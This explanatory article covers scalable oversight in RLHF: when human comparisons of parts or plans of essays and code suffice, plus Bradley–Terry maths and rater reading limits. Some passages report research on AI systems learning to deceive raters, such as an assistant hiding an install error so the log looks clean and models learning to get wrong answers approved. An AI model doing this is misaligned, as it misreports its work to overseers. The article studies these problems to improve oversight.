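# Judging AI essays and code part by part: why feedback on complex work needs more than one level

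## What does it mean to compare AI work part by part?

Developers train many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, on human choices. A rater looks at two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. This works well for short answers but is harder with a forty-page report or a program with hundreds of functions, because the rater has to read both versions in full before choosing. One proposed remedy is to compare the work part by part. Raters compare pieces small enough to judge, such as two versions of one argument in an essay, and may separately compare the plans that join the pieces. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can keep supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided.

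### Learning from comparisons

In *Lecture 2* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert compares two answers a language model might give when a user asks it to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other refers vaguely to light, the atmosphere and physics. The rater picks the first, without having to write a good answer or score either one. Much of the appeal of comparing answers is that, as Lambert argues in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

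Raters cannot look at everything the system might write, so developers fit a second model to the choices raters have made. This reward model takes a request and an output and returns a single number as the output's score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score. Developers then train the original system to write outputs that score highly, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to write or do next, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to earn more reward.

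In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran this loop on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at once. In the first, the policy acted and a learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. In the second, software picked pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person, who chose one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the choices so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, so an experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, even though it is far from obvious how to write a reward formula for that movement by hand.

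To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, the probability that A wins the comparison is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of two points gives 0.88 and a gap of three gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate how often the stronger one wins.

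Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by finding scores that would make those choices likely. For each pair, it is meant to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order affect training most.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 4 therefore has meaning only relative to another output's score, and the evidence for that difference has to come from raters who compared the two outputs, or who compared both with something else.

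Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation and lists several ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind any single score. They change while people are labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and on complex material they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any given response was random. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips' scores grows, but a distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

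### An essay and a program

In the formula, A and B can be two-second clips, whole essays or single paragraphs. Comparing by parts begins with choosing which of these to compare.

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, NeurIPS 2024) uses a long argumentative essay as its running example. A high-level policy chooses the arguments one at a time, giving instructions such as "add an argument using X". Lower-level policies each take one instruction, together with the essay so far, and write out the argument. The sequence of arguments is the plan, and each written-out argument is a part. A developer could instead train a single policy to write the whole essay and ask raters to choose between finished essays. Training policies at more than one level, as the paper does, is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. Its stock example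 is a maze of rooms, in which the upper policy picks a door and the lower one walks to it.

Comparing part by part reduces how much a rater has to take in at once. For an essay of six 250-word arguments, a rater judging the whole essay reads 1,500 words, while a rater judging by parts reads either one argument or the plan, a list of six points. Yan and Lipton's model assumes a hard limit on length. Raters give reliable answers about anything up to the length of the plan or of one part, whichever is longer, but not about the full essay. This cutoff is a simplification, since a real reader's attention presumably fades gradually.

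The order of the arguments also matters. A later argument may rest on an earlier one, so the upper policy has to make a series of linked decisions. The lower policies have to make the arguments that the plan called for, and the text should also be clear and well phrased, because both qualities make the essay more persuasive. In the model, the value of the whole essay is the sum of the rewards for its parts.

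Code divides in a similar way, into a main function that sets out the order of the work and helper functions that it calls to do it. In a program that reads a shop's sales records, removes duplicate entries and prints a total for each month, the main function is the plan, here three calls, and each helper is a part. Two versions of the helper that removes duplicates might differ in whether they catch entries that match except for a capital letter. If one version of the main function removed duplicates before adding up the totals and another did so afterwards, a programmer could spot the mistake in the second without reading any of the helpers.

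### What a rater can be asked

Once the work has parts and a plan, there are three different comparisons to choose from.

| Comparison | Essay | Program | What can differ between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-output | Which essay is better? | Which program is better? | Anything |
| Part-level | Which version of this argument is better? | Which version of this helper function is better? | How well one sub-task is carried out |
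| Plan-level | Which outline is better? | Which main function is better? | The choice and order of sub-tasks |

In a part-level comparison, which Yan and Lipton call low-level feedback, the rater compares two attempts at the same sub-task, such as an essay's argument about cost. In a plan-level comparison, which they call high-level feedback, the rater compares outlines and has to imagine the missing text, either as a perfect writer would write it or as the current system would. Yan and Lipton assume that choices at both levels follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

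A working tool already lets readers choose between drafts of each part of a report. *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that search the web and write long reports with citations, about 17 sections per report in the paper's data. The tool first fixes a short gist for every section. It can then offer up to three drafts of each: a quick sketch from the language model's own knowledge, a draft checked against one round of searching, and a draft based on longer research. The reader may keep the sketch of one section and the most heavily researched draft of another, so the finished report combines sections of unequal depth. The gists, which make up the plan, stay the same whichever drafts the reader picks. Picking one draft out of three yields two comparisons, the winner against each of the others. In a test with simulated users, Jiang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry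 model to such choices to learn what each user valued.

### Parts and aspects

Splitting the work into parts is different from splitting the judgement into aspects, though the two are easy to confuse. An aspect is a quality of the whole work, such as accuracy or style, so a rater who scores only an essay's accuracy still has to read the entire essay. When raters compare two versions of one argument, they read only those versions, but they have to weigh accuracy, style and every other quality in a single choice.

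Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give an example of a split by aspects. Someone who wanted to train a system to write fantasy novels would have to read each novel before judging it, which is slow and expensive. They suggest giving this person AI assistants that summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant covers one aspect of the whole book, which is easier than writing a novel. They warn that the list of aspects has to be complete, because training may push any unchecked quality in an arbitrary and unwelcome direction.

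The *FrankenReport* study evaluated drafts both by section and by aspect. One hundred participants gave each draft of a section an overall rating from 1 to 5, while automatic measures scored drafts for coherence, engagingness, organisation, informativeness and factuality. The same section can improve on one aspect and get worse on another. On average, one round of searching raised factuality from 0.60 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered coherence from 4.39 to 4.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. These changes are small compared with the variation between sections, but Jiang and colleagues' explanation is plausible: a search can bring in loosely relevant material that breaks up a fluent draft.

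They also looked for the weighted sum of the five aspect scores that best matched people's overall ratings. It correlated with those ratings at 0.58, on the same data used to find the weights. The five scores did not capture a fair amount of what people valued in a section, perhaps partly because some aspects weren't measured and partly because the automatic measures were crude.

Comparing work part by part does not separate the different aspects of its quality. Lambert points out that an ordinary reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, and a reward model for single arguments would do the same for a smaller piece of text. A rater could split the work both ways by comparing two versions of one argument for accuracy alone. Developers have also tried finer labels, down to marking individual stretches of text as good or bad, but according to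 Lambert few use them extensively.

### Where the idea comes from

Christiano and colleagues (2017) were already using short clips to judge long behaviour. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. With clips, the 2017 team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. However, a clip is an arbitrary slice that need not match any sub-task, and the two clips being compared generally begin in different situations. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had suggested dividing work by sub-task in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where an agent might delegate jobs to sub-agents and reward each for finishing its own. They added that a person could supply those rewards directly if learning needed little enough data.

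Two 2018 proposals used this idea to make hard judgements out of easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer unaided, and the next round starts from this stronger system. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network security as an example. A person who could not judge the defence of a whole network might still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Checking only the servers and routers separately would miss those interactions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five toy problems,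 such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and used a hand-written program to divide them. They acknowledge that these experiments are no evidence that people can divide real work well.

Leike and colleagues made the other proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which systems that have learned easier jobs help a person judge a system that is learning a harder one, as the assistants do for the fantasy novel. A short passage in the same paper, on "hierarchical feedback", comes closest to comparison at two levels. A person would give low-level feedback on spelling, fluency and tone, and high-level feedback on plot and character, which no one can judge from a single paragraph. The passage doesn't separate parts from aspects, and Leike and colleagues offered it as a direction for research, without an experiment or proof. Six years later, Yan and Lipton formalised the two levels mathematically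 and worked out when a system needs feedback on both.

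## Why not have people judge the whole essay or program?

Comparing whole essays or programs lets raters judge what people will use, and a rater who reads the whole work can notice faults that run across several parts. But as the work gets longer, raters stop reading all of it, a single choice has to sum up their judgement of many parts, and training starts to favour work that looks good at a glance.

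### How much people read

Comparing two 1,500-word essays means reading 3,000 words, which takes about 12 minutes at 250 words a minute. Comparing two versions of one 250-word argument takes about two minutes, plus some time to catch up on the essay so far.

Raters skip text even when it is much shorter than 1,500 words. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers. To see what people read, they blurred the text until the mouse pointer passed over it. A question and its two answers averaged 356 words, after the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the examples. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. Skipping can be sensible, since one answer is sometimes plainly bad from its first lines. Participants also earned only $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so an expert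 with more at stake might read more.

How much length harms the judgements themselves is less clear. In the preference data behind *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to infer the strength of people's preferences, raters agreed only slightly less on longer texts (a median correlation of −0.07 between length and agreement). But agreement is a poor measure of accuracy here, because two people who both read only the opening may well agree.

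In Yan and Lipton's model, the whole work has H_h × H_l steps, where H_h is the number of steps in the plan and H_l is the number in each part. The hard limit on length applies to the larger of these two numbers, max(H_h, H_l). With a limit of 250, a rater working at two levels could in principle supervise an essay of 250 arguments with 250 words each, or 62,500 words.

Yan and Lipton assumed this limit and did not measure it. In their model it also depends on how the developer divides the work, though it should depend on the reader. Dividing a 1,500-word essay into three arguments instead of six raises the length up to which raters are assumed to be reliable from 250 words to 500. The answers in the mouse-tracking study averaged under 150 words each, so raters may not read a 250-word part in full either. Experiments that directly compare judgements of parts with judgements of wholes are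 a better guide than the assumption.

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

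The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%, so most of the lost reviews were ones with written comments. The engineers were approving changes for use rather than choosing between outputs to train a model, but they faced the same shortage of reading time. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI adoption, with no cap on spending on AI tools, so other firms may have less AI-written code to review.

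Open-source projects give a more mixed picture. In AI research code from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. In a different sample of open-source work, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person with an AI tool were closed without explicit review.

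### One choice for many parts

Even a rater who reads every word of two essays makes only one choice between them. That choice carries at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If each essay has six arguments, there are at least six such questions, since either essay could have the better first argument, the better second argument and so on. The answers to six questions can form 2⁶ = 64 different patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

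Suppose essay A is one point better than essay B on four arguments and one point worse on the other two. A's total is two points higher, and under the Bradley–Terry model a rater picks it 88% of the time. The reward model learns to score A above B, but the rater's answer doesn't show which two arguments B handled better.

With enough comparisons of whole essays, a reward model can still learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, because the bad ones turn up more often in losing essays. But each comparison takes about 12 minutes of reading. In the same time, a rater could compare six pairs of arguments, and each judgment would be about a known part of the essay.

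One bit is also an upper limit that real raters don't reach. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to repeat their own comparisons of chatbot answers, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. Suppose each person has a settled preference and departs from it at random with probability e. The chance that two choices match is then (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e is 0.2. The information in a choice with that error rate is

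1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At that rate, three or four choices supply as much information as one error-free choice. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is tiny and participants could also answer that the two were about the same.

Differences between people add more noise. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistently raters judged the same material, using a coefficient where 1 means perfect consistency. The coefficient for single raters judging text was 0.241, which counts as poor. Reaching moderate reliability roughly tripled the cost of collecting ratings, and reaching good reliability multiplied it by about nine. Comparisons of individual parts will be noisy too, but repeating one costs much less than asking several people to read two whole essays.

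Developers can try to get more information from each reading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, so that they read the prompt once for all four. A choice among four gives up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, but the rater also has to read twice as many outputs. The method therefore saves only the time spent rereading the prompt, which is almost nothing when the prompt is a sentence and the outputs are essays.

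Raters can also give reasons. De Langis and colleagues had participants choose one after each comparison, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". These reasons identify a quality of the answer but not where it appears in the text.

Without such detail, researchers can struggle to tell why a rater chose one output over another. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether people preferred outputs that the researchers had built to be better. Raters picked the better outputs more often than chance, but about 66% of that advantage was associated with the length of the outputs. The better outputs tended to be longer, so the raters may have been rewarding quality, length or both.

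### What partial reading rewards

Ziegler and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in 2019, when they used 60,000 human choices to train a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Yet the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. An even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the article or post, beat the human-written summaries 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit.

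The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copied text, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They could not be sure, because their instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and the copied summaries were accurate more often. In a check of 30 news articles, 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, against 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. All these summaries were at most 75 tokens, or roughly 55 words, so raters may take shortcuts even on short outputs, especially when checking one properly means reading a longer source.

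Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value. The rater sees only an observation O(s), guesses at the rest, and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value. The standard training method treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so in place of G(s) it learns

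G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over the possibilities s′ that the rater believes in after seeing O(s)

Training then pushes the system towards whatever looks best to the rater. In their example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails. In one version the log shows the error, and in the other the assistant redirects the error message so the user never sees it. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers the second version, so training reinforces hiding errors.

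The same thing can happen with a half-read essay. Suppose raters read the first three of six arguments and assume the rest are about as good. Essay A's arguments score 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of 9. Essay B's arguments score 2 each, for a total of 12. The raters estimate 18 for A and 12 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick A more than 99% of the time, while raters who read everything would pick B 95% of the time. A system trained on the first group's choices would learn to write strong openings and neglect the rest.

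Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that scores best on G_obs is not truly the best one, it shows at least one of two faults compared with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the result by more than they would under the best policy. In overjustification, the system sacrifices some real value to correct a rater who would otherwise underestimate the result. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with examples from cleaning the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room while his parents were trying to watch television, so that they could see him working, is overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive, since trial and error during training is enough to produce either behaviour.

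The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who don't know exactly how the system behaves. Researchers dispute whether ordinary training produces a large effect of this kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. After the models trained on scores meant to imitate human judgement, people's approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one set-up and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Their approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

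Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. It had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer to about 86–88% of the questions, and the reward model was never given the passages. They fixed and reran one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They report that the original authors defended the limited information as a deliberate design choice, since human raters often work with limited information too.

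The criticism makes the size of the increase doubtful. The approval rates from before this training are more reliable evidence, and they were already high. People approved over 40% of the wrong answers when they had three minutes with passages of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most could read in that time.

### Tests and AI reviewers

A rater does not always have to read the work, though. A developer can test a program by running it on inputs whose correct output is known. For the program that totals a shop's monthly sales, a test might supply two copies of the same sale that differ only in a capital letter and check that the total counts the sale once. The test is just as easy to run whether the program has three helper functions or three hundred, and it can catch mistakes in how the helpers fit together. With enough good tests, judging whole programs stays practical even when they are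 too long for anyone to read.

How easily a wrong program can fool a person depends on the tests. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, while the benchmark supplied an average of 34 per problem. The researchers then trained a model to pass the two easiest benchmark tests for each problem. Some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater had written. One program that fooled a rater this way passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training. Even so, it shows that a few simple tests are not enough to establish that a program is correct.

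Tests are also a poor measure of whether the next programmer will understand the code, and they are much less useful for essays. Software can check whether a quotation matches its source, but it cannot test whether the argument is convincing by running the essay.

AI-written critiques can cover both kinds of work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Quality did not drop suddenly. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

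These measures are coarse, and He and colleagues say they miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The results are evidence against the fear that quality would collapse as AI reviewers replaced people, but they don't establish that an AI reviewer finds the problems a careful person would. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

Even with AI review, people did not review the remaining changes quickly. Allowing for author, month and size, AI-authored pull requests at the company took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds,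 so the kind of extra work may differ between projects.

A critique can also bring back the problem that Lang and colleagues describe. A rater who reads a one-page critique instead of a forty-page report sees only what the critique mentions, and may assume that the sections it doesn't mention are sound. Critiques are more useful when they point to something the rater can check, such as a paragraph that misstates its source. The rater can then compare the two in a few minutes, which amounts to judging one part of the report.

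## Why are comparisons of the parts not enough by themselves?

Raters who compare two versions of one argument can find the better version, but their choices may not show whether the essay should make that argument at all. When planning the essay, for example, the writer may have to choose between an argument about cost and an argument about safety. Raters who only compare versions of the same argument never compare these two.

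The same gap appears in code. One version of the sales program's main function might call a helper that deletes exact duplicates, while another might call a helper that merges near-duplicates. Raters can pick the best version of each helper without learning which helper the program should call.

Yan and Lipton prove (Proposition 1) that for any deterministic method of choosing a plan from part-level comparisons, there is a task on which it picks the wrong plan. More part-level comparisons do not reduce the loss on that task.

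### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an essay needs only one argument, either A or B, and the system can write two drafts of each. A's drafts are worth 2 points and 1 point. The developer doesn't know what B's drafts are worth, and there are two possibilities.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A's drafts | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Value of B's drafts | 5 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Chance that A's better draft beats A's worse draft | 0.73 | 0.73 |
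| Chance that B's better draft beats B's worse draft | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance that A's better draft beats B's better draft | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Argument the essay should make | B | A |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two scores affects the rater's choice, and the two drafts of each argument are one point apart in both worlds. If raters compare each pair a thousand times, the better draft therefore wins about 731 times in either world. A million comparisons would estimate that rate more precisely, but they would not help the developer work out which world this is.

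A learner that sees only these comparisons therefore has to choose the same argument in both worlds. If it chooses A, it gets 2 points in World 1 instead of a possible 5, a regret of 3. If it chooses B, it loses 1 point in World 2.

A single comparison of A's best draft with B's is far more useful. A win for A's draft is about 15 times as likely in World 2 as in World 1, while a win for B's draft is about 3.5 times as likely in World 1 as in World 2. A developer who starts with even odds and sees B win three times in a row can put the odds on World 1 at about 44 to 1.

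Yan and Lipton's proof has the same structure. It uses a task with a single planning step and two possible sub-tasks. Each attempt at a sub-task has a list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Two of the features are labels. The first is 1 for every attempt at the first sub-task and 0 for every attempt at the second, and the second label is the reverse. In one world, the second label has a positive weight C′ and the first has a weight of 0. In the other world, the weights are swapped. All attempts at the same sub-task have the same labels, so the labels never affect a part-level comparison. Whichever sub-task the learner picks, its regret is C′ in one of the two worlds.

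In the proof, the remaining features have no weight, so raters comparing two attempts at the same sub-task effectively choose at random. But the problem can arise even when raters are informative, as in the table, where their choices identify the better draft of each argument.

Choosing at random wouldn't help the learner much either. If it picks A with probability p, its expected loss is 3p in World 1 and 1 − p in World 2. The worst-case expected loss is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.75 in both worlds. More part-level data doesn't reduce this loss.

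Proposition 1 concerns the worst case, and a learner can do better through luck or prior knowledge. For example, a language model trained on many essays may already produce sensible outlines. But it would have learned which argument to make from that earlier training, not from the part-level comparisons.

### What cancels

The general reason is easiest to see by splitting the score of a draft into two pieces, one for the argument and one for how well the draft carries it out:

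r(draft) = c(argument) + q(draft)

When a rater compares two drafts of argument A, the difference in scores is

[c(A) + q(draft 1)] − [c(A) + q(draft 2)] = q(draft 1) − q(draft 2)

The term c(A) cancels out of part-level comparisons. But when the planner chooses between arguments A and B, the difference in their scores includes c(A) − c(B), which no part-level comparison has measured. This matters because each argument has its own unknown constant. A single constant added to every score in the essay would not affect the choice.

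Ordinary chatbot training leaves the same thing undetermined. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, notes that raising the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount does not change any predicted choice between them. This rarely matters for a chatbot, because the user supplies the prompt and the system only chooses among answers to it. But a system that plans an essay in effect chooses its own prompts, so it needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

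Part-level comparisons therefore leave no such gap when the plan is already fixed. FrankenReport, for example, fixes the gists in advance, so every version of a report contains the same constants, which also cancel when versions are compared.

### Linking the comparisons

Statisticians had a general form of this condition long before anyone applied it to AI feedback. If each item is drawn as a dot, with a line between any two items that someone has compared, the dots may fall into separate groups with no lines between them. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that "no amount of data" can then rank an item in one group against an item in another. For example, if the teams in two football leagues never play each other, each league's table may be accurate, but neither shows which league's champion is stronger. The drafts of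 A and the drafts of B are two such groups, and comparing one draft of A with one draft of B joins them.

Estimating the size of the gap takes more than one link. Bong and Rinaldo give the stronger condition, which goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this by drawing arrows from winners to losers and requiring a path along the arrows from any item to any other. If B's drafts win every comparison with A's drafts, raising B's scores always improves the Bradley–Terry model's fit, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

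In World 1, A's better draft beats B's better draft only about once in 21 comparisons, so a developer might need around 20 comparisons between the two to get a finite estimate of the gap. Knowing which argument is better is enough to choose between two single arguments. In longer essays, the size of the gap also matters, because an outline with one excellent argument and one weak one may or may not beat an outline with two decent ones.

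The simplest way to create links is to ask raters to compare drafts of different arguments. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt. They also argue that comparisons across prompts should be more accurate on average, because the scores tend to be further apart and raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. In one of their examples, the scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve and raters choose correctly about 67.5% of the time. With twice the variance, they choose correctly about 72.5% of the time. The variance would double if average quality varied as much between arguments as quality does between drafts of one argument.

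This calculation assumes that, for a given gap in scores, comparing answers to different prompts is no harder than comparing answers to the same prompt. That is doubtful for a poem and tax advice, but more plausible for two arguments that could fill the same place in an essay, because a rater can reasonably judge which would persuade the reader more.

Raters who compare arguments in isolation can miss what each one contributes to the plan, since the same argument may be more useful as the third step than as the first. When raters compare plans, they can consider the whole sequence, but they have to imagine the missing text.

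Comparing parts has another limit when plans differ in length. Even a connected set of comparisons fixes the arguments' scores only up to a constant added to all of them. Adding 1 to every score adds 6 to an outline with six arguments but only 5 to an outline with five, so comparisons between single arguments cannot show whether a sixth argument improves the essay or only makes it longer. Yan and Lipton avoid this problem because all plans in their model have the same number of steps.

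### Scores instead of choices

The two worlds are easy to tell apart if raters can give each draft a score on a shared scale. A rater would give A's better draft a 2 in both worlds, and B's better draft a 5 in World 1 and a 1 in World 2. No one has to compare A with B directly, because their scores are on the same scale. Even if individual scores are noisy, averaging enough of them will distinguish the worlds.

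Yan and Lipton prove that with scores of this kind, part-level feedback is enough to learn both the plan and the parts. Their Theorem 1 bounds the total regret, which is the shortfall from the best plan and parts available under the given way of dividing the work. The bound is the sum of the regret from each sub-task, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of essays. With a standard learning method for the sub-tasks, the bound over K essays grows roughly as √K, so the bound on the average regret per essay shrinks roughly as 1/√K. Training on a hundred times as many essays would cut the bound on the average to about a tenth.

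Running time in a program has the necessary properties. A millisecond is the same in every helper, and if the program calls each helper once, in sequence, their times add up to the total. A developer can therefore work out which main function will be faster by measuring each helper separately.

Human ratings seldom work this well. A rater might give B's better draft 9 out of 10 in both worlds because it is about as good as any version of that argument could be. That score only grades the draft against others of its kind, so it leaves out the same constant that comparisons do. The points on the scale also have to be equal in size, because a plan's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observe that ordinary rating scales lack this property, since an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated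 1 out of 5. According to Lambert, almost all developers train on comparisons and keep ratings only as supplementary information.

Whitfill and Slocum tried money as a more meaningful scale. They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer to a prompt with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, but they evidently contained useful information about how much each difference mattered.

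Knowing how much raters would pay for the better draft would still not solve the problem of A and B. In both worlds, a rater would pay 1 point's worth of money for the better draft of A and the same for the better draft of B. In Whitfill and Slocum's mathematics, each prompt can have its own constant, which cancels out of the payments just as it cancels out of the choices.

The payments address a different gap, which is the size of each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices alone can't always identify the best model, using two sets of preferences that agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Yan and Lipton let raters' error rates reveal those sizes, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, but their planner still doesn't know the starting level of each argument. A developer could find that level by asking what a rater would pay to replace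 A's best draft with B's best draft. The rater would pay 3 in World 1 but would want to be paid 1 in World 2.

### When the parts already vary enough

Comparisons within each part can sometimes be enough, even without a shared scale. Ordinary reward models already rely on something similar. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset compares each answer only once, so a thousand answers yield 500 separate pairs with no links between them. If each answer's score were independent of the others, nobody could rank them all from these pairs. Reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text, so what one comparison shows about a feature applies to every other text that has it.

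Suppose a draft's score is 2 × evidence + 1 × clarity, and the developer can measure both features but doesn't know the weights 2 and 1.

| Draft | Evidence | Clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first draft | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A, second draft | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, first draft | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| B, second draft | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A's drafts differ only in clarity, by one unit. Raters prefer the clearer one 73% of the time, and under the Bradley–Terry model that rate corresponds to a gap of 1, so the weight on clarity must be 1. B's drafts differ only in evidence. Raters prefer the better-supported one 88% of the time, which gives a weight of 2. The developer can now compare the first draft of A with the first draft of B:

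2 × (1 − 3) + 1 × (2 − 1) = −3

B is ahead by 3 points, although no rater has ever compared A with B.

Suppose there is a third feature, repetition. Argument B repeats a point from earlier in the essay, so repetition equals 1 for every draft of B and 0 for every draft of A. If its weight is w, the gap between A and B becomes −3 − w. If readers don't mind the repetition, w is 0 and B is still 3 points better. If they mind it strongly and w is −4, A is 1 point better. Either way, the part-level results are 73% and 88%. Raters could reveal w only by comparing drafts that differ in repetition, and drafts of the same argument never do.

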